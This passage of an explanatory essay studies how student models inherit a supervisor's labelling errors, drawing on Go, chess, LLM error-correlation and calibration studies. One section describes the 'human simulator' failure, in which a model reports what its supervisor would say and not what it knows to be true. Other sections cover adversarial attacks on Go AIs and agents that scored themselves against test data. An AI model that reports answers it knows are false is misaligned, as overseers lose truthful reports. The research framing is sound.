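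The number of labels that correct the student helps explain the result. If a student already answers 78% of the items correctly, about 440 of 2,000 true labels will differ from its own answers, as will about 6,600 of 30,000. The student can learn most from those corrections. Its own labels hardly ever differ from its answers, however many it produces. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's probabilities already approximate the process that generated the data well.

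Self-labelling can also elicit the wrong skill. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements that had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. Most of the methods they tested sorted the statements by leaning, even when the prompt asked which were true, because leaning was more prominent to the model. An outside supervisor, human or model, can at least make clear which distinction it means.

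This matters for the GPT-4o results because they come from datasets of about 2,500 items, a size at which labels mostly elicit what the student already knows. GPT-4o's labels correct the student where GPT-4o is right and the student is wrong, so with more data they might outperform the student's own labels. But they also replace some of the student's correct answers with wrong ones. If true labels gain ten points from a larger dataset and GPT-4o's systematic errors hold its student back, the 3.0-point gap on GSM8K understates how much those errors would reduce performance at scale. The follow-up compared only true labels and self-labelling, so it doesn't show how well a separate supervisor's labels would keep up with true labels as the dataset grows.

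### Human moves against search in Go

Board games provide an older and much larger comparison, in which networks clearly did learn from the labels. Success can also be measured independently of any labeller, because a network that has learned better moves wins more games.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) trained two copies of the same neural network. One learned to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and got its labels from a search.

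In each position, the network proposes promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search then looks ahead along 1,600 lines of play, exploring moves more often if they turn out well. The moves it explores most often get the highest probabilities, and the network learns to match this distribution as a soft label. The network also learns to predict who won each game, which is determined by the rules. As the network improves, the same search produces better labels.

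The search was a far stronger player than its student. On the Elo scale used to rate Go programs, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The final version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when its network played alone, choosing the move to which it assigned the highest probability.

In the direct comparison, AlphaGo Zero was beating the player trained on human moves within the first 24 hours of training. But it was worse at predicting what human professionals would do:

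| Training | Matched professionals' moves | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Search, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Search, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

An evaluator who took professional moves as the correct answers would have ranked the weaker player first. The last column suggests that the search-trained network nevertheless judged professionals' positions better. (The text of the paper has this the other way round, but lower error is better and the figures in its table are unambiguous.)

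However, a stronger network can also be better at predicting human moves. The larger search-trained network was much stronger than the smaller one and also matched professionals' moves more often. Professionals play many good moves, so a network that improves will agree with them on those. The network trained on human moves matched professionals even more often, presumably because it also learned moves that are typical of people but not the best.

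AlphaGo Zero's training method beat imitation of amateurs by a wide margin, but we can't tell how much of that margin came from more accurate labels, because the two methods also differed in other ways. The human labels came from amateurs, so the experiment compared a superhuman supervisor with a fairly weak human one. Each human label was a single move, while the search gave a probability for each possible move. AlphaGo Zero also learned from 4.9 million games against itself, so it practised on the positions that its own play led to.

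Another match in the paper has a similar weakness. AlphaGo Master used the same algorithm and type of network, but also used human games and some hand-designed information about the board. It lost to the larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Human data evidently isn't necessary at that level, but because Master also had hand-designed inputs, we can't conclude that the human data was harmful.

### Engine labels in chess

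Chess researchers have since trained networks directly on labels from a superhuman engine. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess but ignored the moves people had played. Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion labels. The networks trained on these labels were transformers, the type used in language models, and had to choose a move without searching ahead.

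The best student reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament among programs it was rated 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, a gap at which Stockfish would take about 91% of the points. Some of the gap came from the student's limited capacity, since the smallest network reached only 2,025. The student also had to estimate without searching what Stockfish worked out by searching. A supervisor can therefore be much more accurate than any student that learns from it, and in that case the student's limits matter more than the remaining errors in the labels.

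A stronger supervisor can help by providing more labels, as well as more accurate ones. Ruoss and colleagues trained no model on human moves, but they compared two kinds of engine label. Small students that learned a value for every legal move solved 83.3% of chess puzzles, while those that learned only Stockfish's preferred move solved 65.7%. A typical position has about 29 legal moves but only one preferred move, and further tests traced most of the difference in scores to the number of labels. Records of human games also give only one move per position.

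In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one type of network separately on human games and on games an engine had played against itself. The network trained on human games predicted people's moves 57.1% of the time, better than any earlier system. The one trained on engine games added over 100 Elo points to Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine, which went on to beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The two networks served different purposes, and Leela also searches ahead, so these figures don't measure how much weaker a network plays when trained on human labels instead of engine labels.

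Other chess studies support the conclusion from Go that playing strength and similarity to people are largely separate. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) limited how many moves ahead Stockfish could look. Stockfish matched human moves more often when looking one move ahead than when looking five ahead, but less often than when looking 15 ahead. *CHSM8* (2026) trained copies of a general chess network on the games of 14 individual players. The copies became better at predicting 13 of the 14 players, by up to 3.2 points, but their playing strength stayed within 40 Elo points of the original.

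Even a superhuman engine's labels can be wrong. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament position that Stockfish rated as completely winning after examining 11 billion positions. Stockfish's score stayed equivalent to a 99% chance of winning for over 100 moves. A network from the Leela project evaluated the position as a probable draw and found the only move that kept the draw. Researchers who measured student models by their agreement with Stockfish would have marked that evaluation wrong.

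Training on search results also works for language models. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) repeatedly trained a language model on the results of its own search, and its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697 over seven rounds. The rating fell by about 100 points in one round, but it was based on 32 games, which is too few to tell whether the model got worse.

Search can keep improving its labels in this way because the rules of chess and Go let a program test a move by playing on. GPT-4o had no such test when it labelled blog posts or answers to trivia questions, so its mistakes stayed in the data and lowered the student's accuracy by between 3 and 10 points. Neither the Go experiment nor the blog experiment gives a reliable value for M − H, the accuracy a student gains when a model replaces human labellers and nothing else changes. The gain in Go was large, but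 the two networks also learned from different positions and different forms of label. The blog experiment had only 48 pairs with human labels.

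## Which of the supervisor's errors the student repeats

How much accuracy students lost to GPT-4o's wrong labels doesn't show whether they repeated those mistakes or made different ones. The difference matters because a test graded against the supervisor's labels can't detect a repeated mistake, and the student may pass that mistake on when it labels data for its own successor.

### Measuring error inheritance

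Error inheritance is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats, minus the share that a student trained on ground truth makes on the same items. Suppose a supervisor answers 1,000 yes-or-no test questions and gets 200 of them wrong. An experimenter trains two copies of a student on a separate set of questions, one with the supervisor's labels and one with the true answers, and then gives both copies the test:

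| Training labels | Wrong where the supervisor is wrong (200 questions) | Wrong where the supervisor is right (800 questions) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels | 100 | 80 | 82% |
| Ground truth | 40 | 80 | 88% |

The copy trained on the supervisor's labels repeats 50% of the supervisor's errors. The copy trained on ground truth makes 20% of the same errors, presumably because those questions are hard for a model of its kind. The difference of 30 percentage points, or 60 questions, is the error inheritance, and in this case it accounts for the whole six-point difference in accuracy.

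When a question has more than two possible answers, the student repeats an error only if it gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. Counting these errors on the labelled task misses unrelated habits that the student can pick up from its supervisor.

A simpler measure is how often the student and the supervisor agree. A perfect student would agree with an 80%-accurate supervisor on 80% of the questions, so a higher figure means the two share some errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, and concluded that their students were imitating some of its errors. But agreement alone doesn't show whether the student would have made the same errors anyway, so a comparison with the copy of the student trained on ground truth is still necessary.

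### Errors the student can represent

As with the scans from the older machine, a student can copy an error only if it can pick up the pattern behind it. Li and Cai give an exact formula for this effect. It applies to least-squares students like the one in the earlier risk formula, given unlimited training data:

supervisor's error = transmitted part + filtered part

student's risk = floor + transmitted part

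The transmitted part of the supervisor's error is the part the student can represent, and the filtered part is the rest. The floor is the risk the student would have if trained on ground truth. It is above zero if no choice of weights matches the truth exactly.

The labels equal the truth plus the supervisor's error, and training finds the function closest to them that the student can represent. For this kind of student, the closest function to a sum is the sum of the closest functions, so the student learns its best approximation of the truth plus its best approximation of the supervisor's error. The part of the truth it misses is at right angles to everything it can represent. By Pythagoras's theorem, the student's squared error is therefore the square of the part of the truth it misses plus the square of the part of the supervisor's error it learns.

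In Li and Cai's example, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 can produce students with risks of 3 and 6. These figures are consistent with a supervisor's error made up of components of 4 and 1, and a student with a floor of 2, meaning its risk if it inherits none of that error. If the student can represent only the smaller component, its risk is 2 + 1 = 3, lower than the supervisor's. If it can represent only the larger one, its risk is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. In general, the student outperforms the supervisor when the error it filters out is larger than its own floor.

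Now suppose a more capable student can represent the truth and both components of the error. With true labels, its risk would fall to its floor of zero, while the student that can represent only the small component would still have a risk of 2. With the supervisor's labels, however, the more capable student has a risk of 5 and the less capable one has a risk of 3, because the more capable student also copies an error that is too subtle for the other to learn. For example, a supervisor might misread scans only when an older machine and a rare body position coincide, and a small model might never learn that pattern.

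The supervisor's labels aren't enough to predict how much of its error the student will repeat. Li and Cai describe two situations with identical inputs, supervisors and trained students, which differ only in the correct answers. In one, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 lower.

The formula does not hold exactly for nonlinear fine-tuning, which is how developers train language models. A language model has also learned a lot about the task during pretraining, so it may not learn the supervisor's error even if it can represent it.

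### When the student outperforms its supervisor

Burns and colleagues measured weak-to-strong generalization by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

In the invented example, the PGR is (82 − 80) / (88 − 80), or 25%. A student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including the errors, would score 0%, and one that did as well as a student trained on ground truth would score 100%. A student with a positive PGR can still inherit errors, and the student in the example repeats half of its supervisor's.

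PGR is useful only if the strong ceiling is well above the supervisor's accuracy. Stockfish played better than any of the chess networks that learned from it, so PGR's denominator, the ceiling minus the supervisor's accuracy, would probably be negative. An experimenter could still measure how many of Stockfish's errors such a network repeats.

Burns and colleagues' results depended heavily on the task. On 22 language tasks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could rise above 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. On the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, it was usually about 10%.

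Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones. The filtering formula predicts the opposite, because a larger model can represent more kinds of error. But the formula assumes unlimited data, and these students saw a limited dataset only a few times. Burns and colleagues suggest that, under those conditions, the errors of smaller models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit.

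With more training, students repeated more of their supervisors' errors. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 points. But finding that peak requires true labels, which a developer in this position wouldn't have.

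Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Most of the gain came from the student imitating fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with a Llama student about 16 times the size of its Qwen supervisor. The student outperformed the supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence reward helped on 16 of them, but that could be chance, and Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at that size. The basic effect therefore seems robust, but how well methods for strengthening it work depends on the models and the task.

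### Learning the truth or learning the supervisor

A supervisor's labels can fit both a rule of giving the true answer and a rule of giving the answer the supervisor would give. In theoretical work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has learned, a model that follows the supervisor's answers is called a "human simulator" when its supervisors are people. Such a model may give a wrong answer even when it has learned enough to identify the error, because its training rewarded it for doing so.

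A student trained on a supervisor's labels could learn to predict either the correct answer or the supervisor's answer. Both rules fit the labels where the supervisor is right, but only the second fits them where it is wrong. The labels can therefore never favour predicting the correct answer, so any preference for doing so has to come from what the student learned earlier. In EleutherAI's Bayesian description, the training data are better evidence for predicting the supervisor, but the student may start with a much higher prior on predicting the correct answer.

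A hypothetical example shows how these two influences compete. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 20% of items. A student that predicts the truth has to treat the wrong labels as noise, which adds about 0.72 bits of loss per label. A student that predicts the supervisor perfectly avoids this loss. Suppose also that, before training, the student assigns the supervisor's particular pattern of errors a probability 2¹⁰⁰ times lower than the truth, a difference of 100 bits. The extra loss from predicting the truth reaches 100 bits after about 139 items (100 / 0.72), so the student should learn to predict the supervisor only if it trains on more items than that.

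If the supervisor is wrong on only 1% of items, recording its errors takes 0.08 bits per label, and the student needs about 1,240 labels to make the same switch. For a dataset of a given size, the student is therefore less likely to learn the errors of a more accurate supervisor. But model labels are cheap, so developers who adopt them may use far more of them. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation does fit the fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw later in training.

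How readily a student repeats its supervisor's errors depends on how familiar those errors are. Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may understate how hard it will be to stop students from imitating human supervisors. Language models learn from so much human writing that they may already be good at predicting what people would say. A student might also find a model supervisor easy to predict if the student's pretraining text contained many of that model's answers.

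Newer methods try to identify wrong labels before the student learns from them. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats this as a data-selection problem, in which a program learns when to trust the weak supervisor. It warns that confidently wrong labels can be especially harmful when the new items differ from the supervisor's training data.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. A small Qwen model supervised a larger one in judging which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine Claude-based agents reached 97% within five days, although they could check their score on the test data as often as they liked.

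One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 78%, combines the supervisor's labels with the untrained student's own predictions. It estimates how the supervisor's error rate varies between items, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's prediction matches the supervisor's label. Where the supervisor seems unreliable, the method gives more weight to the student's prediction. It then trains the student on the combined labels and repeats the process twice with the improved student.

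The researchers then tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. They attribute this to the untrained model showing only weak preferences in the production comparisons, which gave the method little basis for correcting labels. They had asked the model only for a single-letter answer, so a better way of asking might have worked. But the result fits the theory that prior knowledge can protect a student from wrong labels only where the student has that knowledge and the method can draw it out.

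### Errors that models share

Replacing people with a model changes which errors enter the training data. In the invented example at the start, the people and the model shared 120 errors, which stay in the data after the switch. Slips due to tiredness or lack of time are likely to disappear. Popular misconceptions may well remain, because the model learned from text in which people repeat them.

The student has usually learned from much of the same text as its supervisor. If it already shares the supervisor's mistake, it has no better answer to give in place of the wrong label. Measured inheritance can still be low, because a student trained on ground truth might make the same mistake on similar questions. Low inheritance can therefore mean either that the student corrected the supervisor's mistakes or that both models had the same weakness from the start, so a developer also has to look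 at the number of errors they share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

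More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and other characteristics. On the first leaderboard, each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised agreement on wrong answers by about five points, while having the same developer raised it by two. On the second, sharing a developer or a basic design mattered more than accuracy. Some agreement is expected because a few wrong options are more plausible than others. Even so, a stronger supervisor may make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them with the student.

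Shared errors also distort evaluation. Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, and this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the answers, because a wrong answer counted as correct when both models had made the same mistake.

Asking several models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one.

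Developers might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing a supervisor from a different model family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this can help. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

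Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share only to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. A more accurate supervisor from the student's own family may therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

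Comparing several supervisors also can't reveal an error that all of them make. As Li and Cai point out, disagreements show only how the supervisors' errors differ. If every supervisor overestimates a quantity by ten, their labels will agree.

### A weakness in Go programs

Superhuman Go programs offer a way to test whether a known error passes from one model to the next. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that these programs badly misjudge some large, ring-shaped groups of stones. An opponent trained to exploit this error can beat them, even though it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned to exploit it by hand and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

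One of these programs is KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its networks learn from games that earlier KataGo networks played against themselves, so each generation supervises the next. The current series began in 2020, and KataGo's training site now lists 944 networks.

The weakness persisted through many generations of networks. After the discovery, KataGo's developer started at most a few tenths of one percent of training games from positions that showed the problem. Later networks defended well against the original attack. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained the attacker, which then won 65% of its games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023. Another version of the attacker won 56% against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

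Other networks developed the same weakness without learning from KataGo, so this may not be error inheritance. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program with a different type of network, a transformer, and trained it only on its own games. An attacker that was adapted to this program beat it in 78% of games.

Training on human games didn't prevent the weakness either. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. In tests based on 24 games by the original attacker, the attack had a 70% chance of succeeding against the network with a conventional design and a 24% chance against the one that combined this design with transformer layers, which relate distant parts of the board more easily.

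We therefore can't tell how much of the weakness in KataGo's later networks came from their predecessors' games. Measuring that would require training one copy of a network on KataGo's games and another on similar games with correct judgments of these positions, then comparing how often each copy fails. None of these studies did this. Their results do suggest that much of the weakness would have appeared anyway and so wouldn't count as inherited.

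Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the positions it misjudges. If networks trained on human games fail too, self-play can't be the whole cause. Those networks would probably fail because such positions are also rare in human games. Changing the supervisor helps little if the new supervisor's data leave out the same cases.

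### Several generations of supervisors

When a student goes on to supervise another student, it passes on both its inherited errors and its new ones. Let e be the supervisor's error rate, r the share of the supervisor's errors that the student also makes, and a the student's error rate on questions that the supervisor answers correctly. For yes-or-no questions:

student's error rate = re + a(1 − e)

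This result becomes e for the next generation. Errors decrease if the student corrects more errors than it adds, that is, if (1 − r)e is larger than a(1 − e). The table shows three cases with constant rates, all starting from a supervisor that is wrong 20% of the time. The first uses the rates from the invented example. In the third, someone checks a random half of each generation's labels against the ground truth and corrects any that are wrong.

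| Generation | 50% repeated, 10% new errors | 90% repeated, 5% new errors | 90% repeated, 5% new errors, half the labels checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original supervisor | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 18.0% | 22.0% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 17.2% | 23.7% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 27.4% | 8.9% |
| Long run | 16.7% | 33.3% | 8.7% |

In the first case, the error rate falls but levels off at 16.7%, above the 12% that a single student would reach with true labels. In the second case, the student repeats 90% of the supervisor's errors and the error rate rises, even though the student adds only half as many new errors as in the first case. Checking half the labels makes the error rate fall sharply instead.

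The fraction of supervisor errors that students repeat is unlikely to stay constant in practice. Students will correct the easy errors first, which leaves the ones they share with their supervisors, so progress may stop sooner than one would expect from the table.

With Li and Cai's linear students and unlimited data, progress stops after one generation. A second student of the same kind can represent everything the first one learned, so it reproduces the first student's labels exactly and has the same risk of 3. A more capable second student also reproduces them exactly, although it would have had a risk of zero if trained on true labels. The first student's floor of 2, which came only from its own limited ability, becomes an error in the second student's training data. The more capable student still does better than if it had learned directly from the original supervisor, which would have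 given it a risk of 5. With limited data, each generation would also add some random error.

Burns and colleagues tried to bridge a large gap in ability between a supervisor and a student language model by training two models of intermediate size, each on labels from the model before it. This raised the final student's accuracy on chess puzzles, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

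EleutherAI had a trained student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the new labels. Two rounds of this gave no consistent improvement over the original student. The group suggests that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever rule is most natural for it, even if that rule is unrelated to the task.

An outside check adds information that the models lack. The rules of Go provided that check for AlphaGo Zero. Most labelling tasks have no such rules, but a developer may be able to get true answers to some questions.

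Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, studied this case mathematically for a simplified language model. In their example, a biased supervisor is better than any possible student, but a student that matches the supervisor's probabilities remains worse than the best student of its kind, however much data it gets. Their alternative method corrects the supervisor using true scores for answers to one set of questions. The student then learns from the corrected supervisor on a different set of questions that have no true scores.

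A student trained this way provably approaches the best possible student, assuming that a single correction to the supervisor works for both sets of questions. If the supervisor has a weakness that appears only in the second set, true scores from the first may not help remove it.

Tseng and colleagues found this kind of gap in Go. For nine rounds, they trained an attacker to beat a KataGo network and then trained the network to resist it. Every game had a definite winner, so the feedback was correct, and the final network beat nearly all the earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search depth. The new attacker exploited the same weakness in a variation that the training games hadn't covered.

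## Whether the student's confidence can be trusted

A student that repeats some of its supervisor's errors can still be useful if its confidence is low on the answers it gets wrong, because people can then check those answers. A hospital might accept the student's reading of a scan when its confidence is at least 95% and send every other scan to a radiologist. This works only if the student is right about 95% of the time when its confidence is 95%. Switching from human labels to a better model's labels can make the student's confidence unreliable even while making its answers more accurate.

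### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

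An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero is perfect. The figure depends partly on how many bins the researchers choose, so small differences between models mean little. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

A model's confidence can be calibrated without separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen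 wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Each of the hypothetical students below answers 80% of the questions correctly. Students B and C answer 95% of one half correctly and 65% of the other.

| Student | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% on one half, 65% on the other | 0 | 0.138 | 0.73 |
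| C | 99% on one half, 90% on the other | 0.145 | 0.170 | 0.73 |

Student C has the worst Brier score but is easy to repair. A developer with some true answers could discover that C is right 95% of the time when it reports 99% confidence, and 65% of the time when it reports 90%. Replacing the reported figures with the measured ones would turn C into student B. No conversion can improve student A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

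### What the student's probability estimates

Under standard training methods, a student has the lowest expected loss when its probabilities match the labels. The chance that a scan shows a disease, the chance that an annotator labels it "diseased" and the probability that another model assigns to disease are three different quantities. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that a student can estimate one of them well and the others badly. Because the student's confidence reflects its labels, it is a reliable guide to the truth only if the labels are reliable.

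Changing the supervisor can turn a student's overconfidence into underconfidence, or the reverse. Suppose that on every scan 70% of annotators would choose the right label, and that their mistakes are random. A student trained on enough of these labels learns to give the right answer with 70% confidence. Since the right answer is always the more common label, the student is right almost every time, so it is underconfident by about 30 percentage points.

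Suppose the supervisor is a model that gives a single answer for each scan, the same one every time, and is right 90% of the time. The labels for a given scan never disagree, so a student that copies the supervisor perfectly has confidence close to 100%. It is also right only 90% of the time, so it is overconfident by about 10 percentage points.

Under the hospital's 95% rule, the student trained on human labels would send every scan to the radiologist even though it was almost always right. The student trained on the model's labels would send none, so the hospital would act on every error that student made.

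The Brier scores of these two students are similar, 0.09 and 0.10, but the first student's confidence is much easier to fix. If the developer changes its 70% to 100%, its Brier score falls to zero. Changing the second student's 100% to 90% makes it calibrated but lowers its Brier score only from 0.10 to 0.09, because its wrong answers still have the same confidence as its right ones.

Calibration is also an average over a particular set of items. The supervisor that misreads every scan from one older machine is right 90% of the time overall, so a student that copied it and gave 90% confidence on every scan would be calibrated for the hospital as a whole. At a clinic that had only the older machine, the student would still give 90% confidence but be wrong on every scan.

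A supervisor can avoid some of this by giving soft labels, which assign a probability to each possible answer. If the supervisor's probabilities are calibrated, a student that matches them on the same kind of items is calibrated too. A developer who stores only the supervisor's most probable answer discards its uncertainty, which can make the student overconfident even when the supervisor was not.

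### Errors that rescaling can and can't repair

Developers often rescale a model's confidence after training to correct it. In temperature scaling, the most common method, they divide all of the model's internal scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 makes the model less confident. In a yes-or-no task, the ranking of its answers by confidence stays the same.

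Sudjianto and Burakov worked out exactly how much this helps in a simple yes-or-no setting. The true probability that an item is positive is Φ(a·x), where a·x is a weighted sum of the item's inputs and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score of 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The supervisor uses its own weights b, so its probability is Φ(b·x). A sufficiently capable student with unlimited data learns to reproduce the supervisor's probability.

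If the supervisor's weights are all twice as large as the true ones, every score doubles, so an item with a true probability of 84% is assigned 98%. The items are still ranked correctly, and halving the scores corrects every probability.

The result is different if the supervisor gives the inputs the wrong relative weights. In the paper's example there are two inputs, and only the first one affects the outcome. The true weights are therefore 1 and 0. Rotating them by 60 degrees gives a supervisor with weights of 0.5 on the relevant input and about 0.87 on the irrelevant one. When this supervisor gives a probability p, the share of items that are really positive is:

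Φ(κ × Φ⁻¹(p)), with κ = 0.378

Only about 78% of the items to which the supervisor assigns a probability of 98% are positive. Multiplying all its scores by 0.378 makes it perfectly calibrated. But its excess Brier risk, the average squared distance between its probabilities and the true ones, falls only from 0.0862 to 0.0634. According to the same formulas, answering 50% every time would give an excess risk of 0.0833. The supervisor was therefore slightly worse than a constant 50% before rescaling, and afterwards it achieves only about a quarter of the possible improvement over that baseline.

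The rest of the error remains because rescaling treats all items with the same score alike. Some items score high because of the relevant input and others because of the irrelevant one, so their true probabilities differ. A calibration test compares the supervisor's probability with the average outcome at each score. After rescaling, the two match, so a developer who looked only at the ECE would wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

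This exact correction depends on the normal distribution. Most classifiers use the logistic curve, which is slightly different, so temperature scaling is only approximately the best correction for them.

### Confidence in the credit-complaint experiment

Sudjianto and Burakov's experiment shows both kinds of error in real data, using 231,521 credit-card complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The supervisor was an ordinary logistic regression that used the words in each complaint, the company and the type of issue to predict whether the complaint would end in a payment.

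The two students were copies of a small language model with half a billion parameters. One was trained on the supervisor's probabilities and the other on actual outcomes. The researchers also asked Qwen3-30B, a much larger model, for forecasts without training it on the task. They used 5,000 complaints from 2024 to recalibrate the supervisor and Qwen3-30B, but did not recalibrate the students.

The table shows results on 10,000 complaints from 2025 and 2026, of which 16.9% ended in a payment. The cost column shows the cost if the bank reviews every complaint with a forecast above 20%. A needless review counts as 0.2 and a missed payment case as 0.8.

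| Source of forecast | Average forecast | Brier score | AUROC | Cost per 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every complaint | 17.1% | 0.141 | 0.50 | 135.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.9% | 0.364 | 0.73 | 100.2 |
| Qwen3-30B, recalibrated | 20.4% | 0.137 | 0.73 | 100.7 |
| Supervisor, recalibrated | 18.3% | 0.124 | 0.77 | 90.0 |
| Student trained on supervisor | 14.3% | 0.121 | 0.78 | 89.6 |
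| Student trained on outcomes | 19.4% | 0.119 | 0.80 | 82.7 |

Qwen3-30B ranked the complaints fairly well by how likely they were to end in payment, but its forecasts were far too confident. It gave the top 30% of complaints a close to 100% chance of payment, and only about three in ten of them ended in payment. Recalibration cut its Brier score from 0.364 to 0.137 and left its AUROC unchanged. The recalibrated forecasts were barely better than giving every complaint the same forecast, and a logistic regression was still clearly better.

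Recalibration mattered for some decisions. With a 30% cutoff and matching costs, it lowered the cost of using Qwen3-30B from 136.7 to 116.0 per 1,000 complaints. Using the same forecast for every complaint would have cost 118.4, so the bank would have done better to ignore the model than to use it uncorrected.

Training on outcomes also helped a simpler student. A classifier trained on outcomes, using the same small language model unchanged, had a cost of 85.4, lower than the 89.6 of the fully trained student that learned from the supervisor's labels. In this experiment, true labels therefore mattered more than the extra flexibility of full training.

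The evidence on the accuracy of the probabilities is weaker. The two students' Brier scores differed by 0.002, which is within the margin of error. On average, one student forecast too few payments and the other too many, so neither was well calibrated. The share of complaints that ended in payment had fallen from 20.6% in the supervisor's training years to 16.6% in the test years, and true labels from the past don't guarantee calibration when conditions change.

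Sudjianto and Burakov also tried a calibration check that goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work. It takes the odds the model gave against each actual outcome and averages them, which should give 1 for a calibrated model. The constant forecast scored 0.99 and the recalibrated Qwen3-30B scored 0.96, but the student trained on outcomes, the best forecaster in the table, scored 1.70. Two thirds of the student's total came from the 1% of complaints with the highest odds. The check did reveal a real fault, because the student was confidently wrong about a few complaints, but a bank that relied on it would have chosen the constant forecast, which is useless, over the student.

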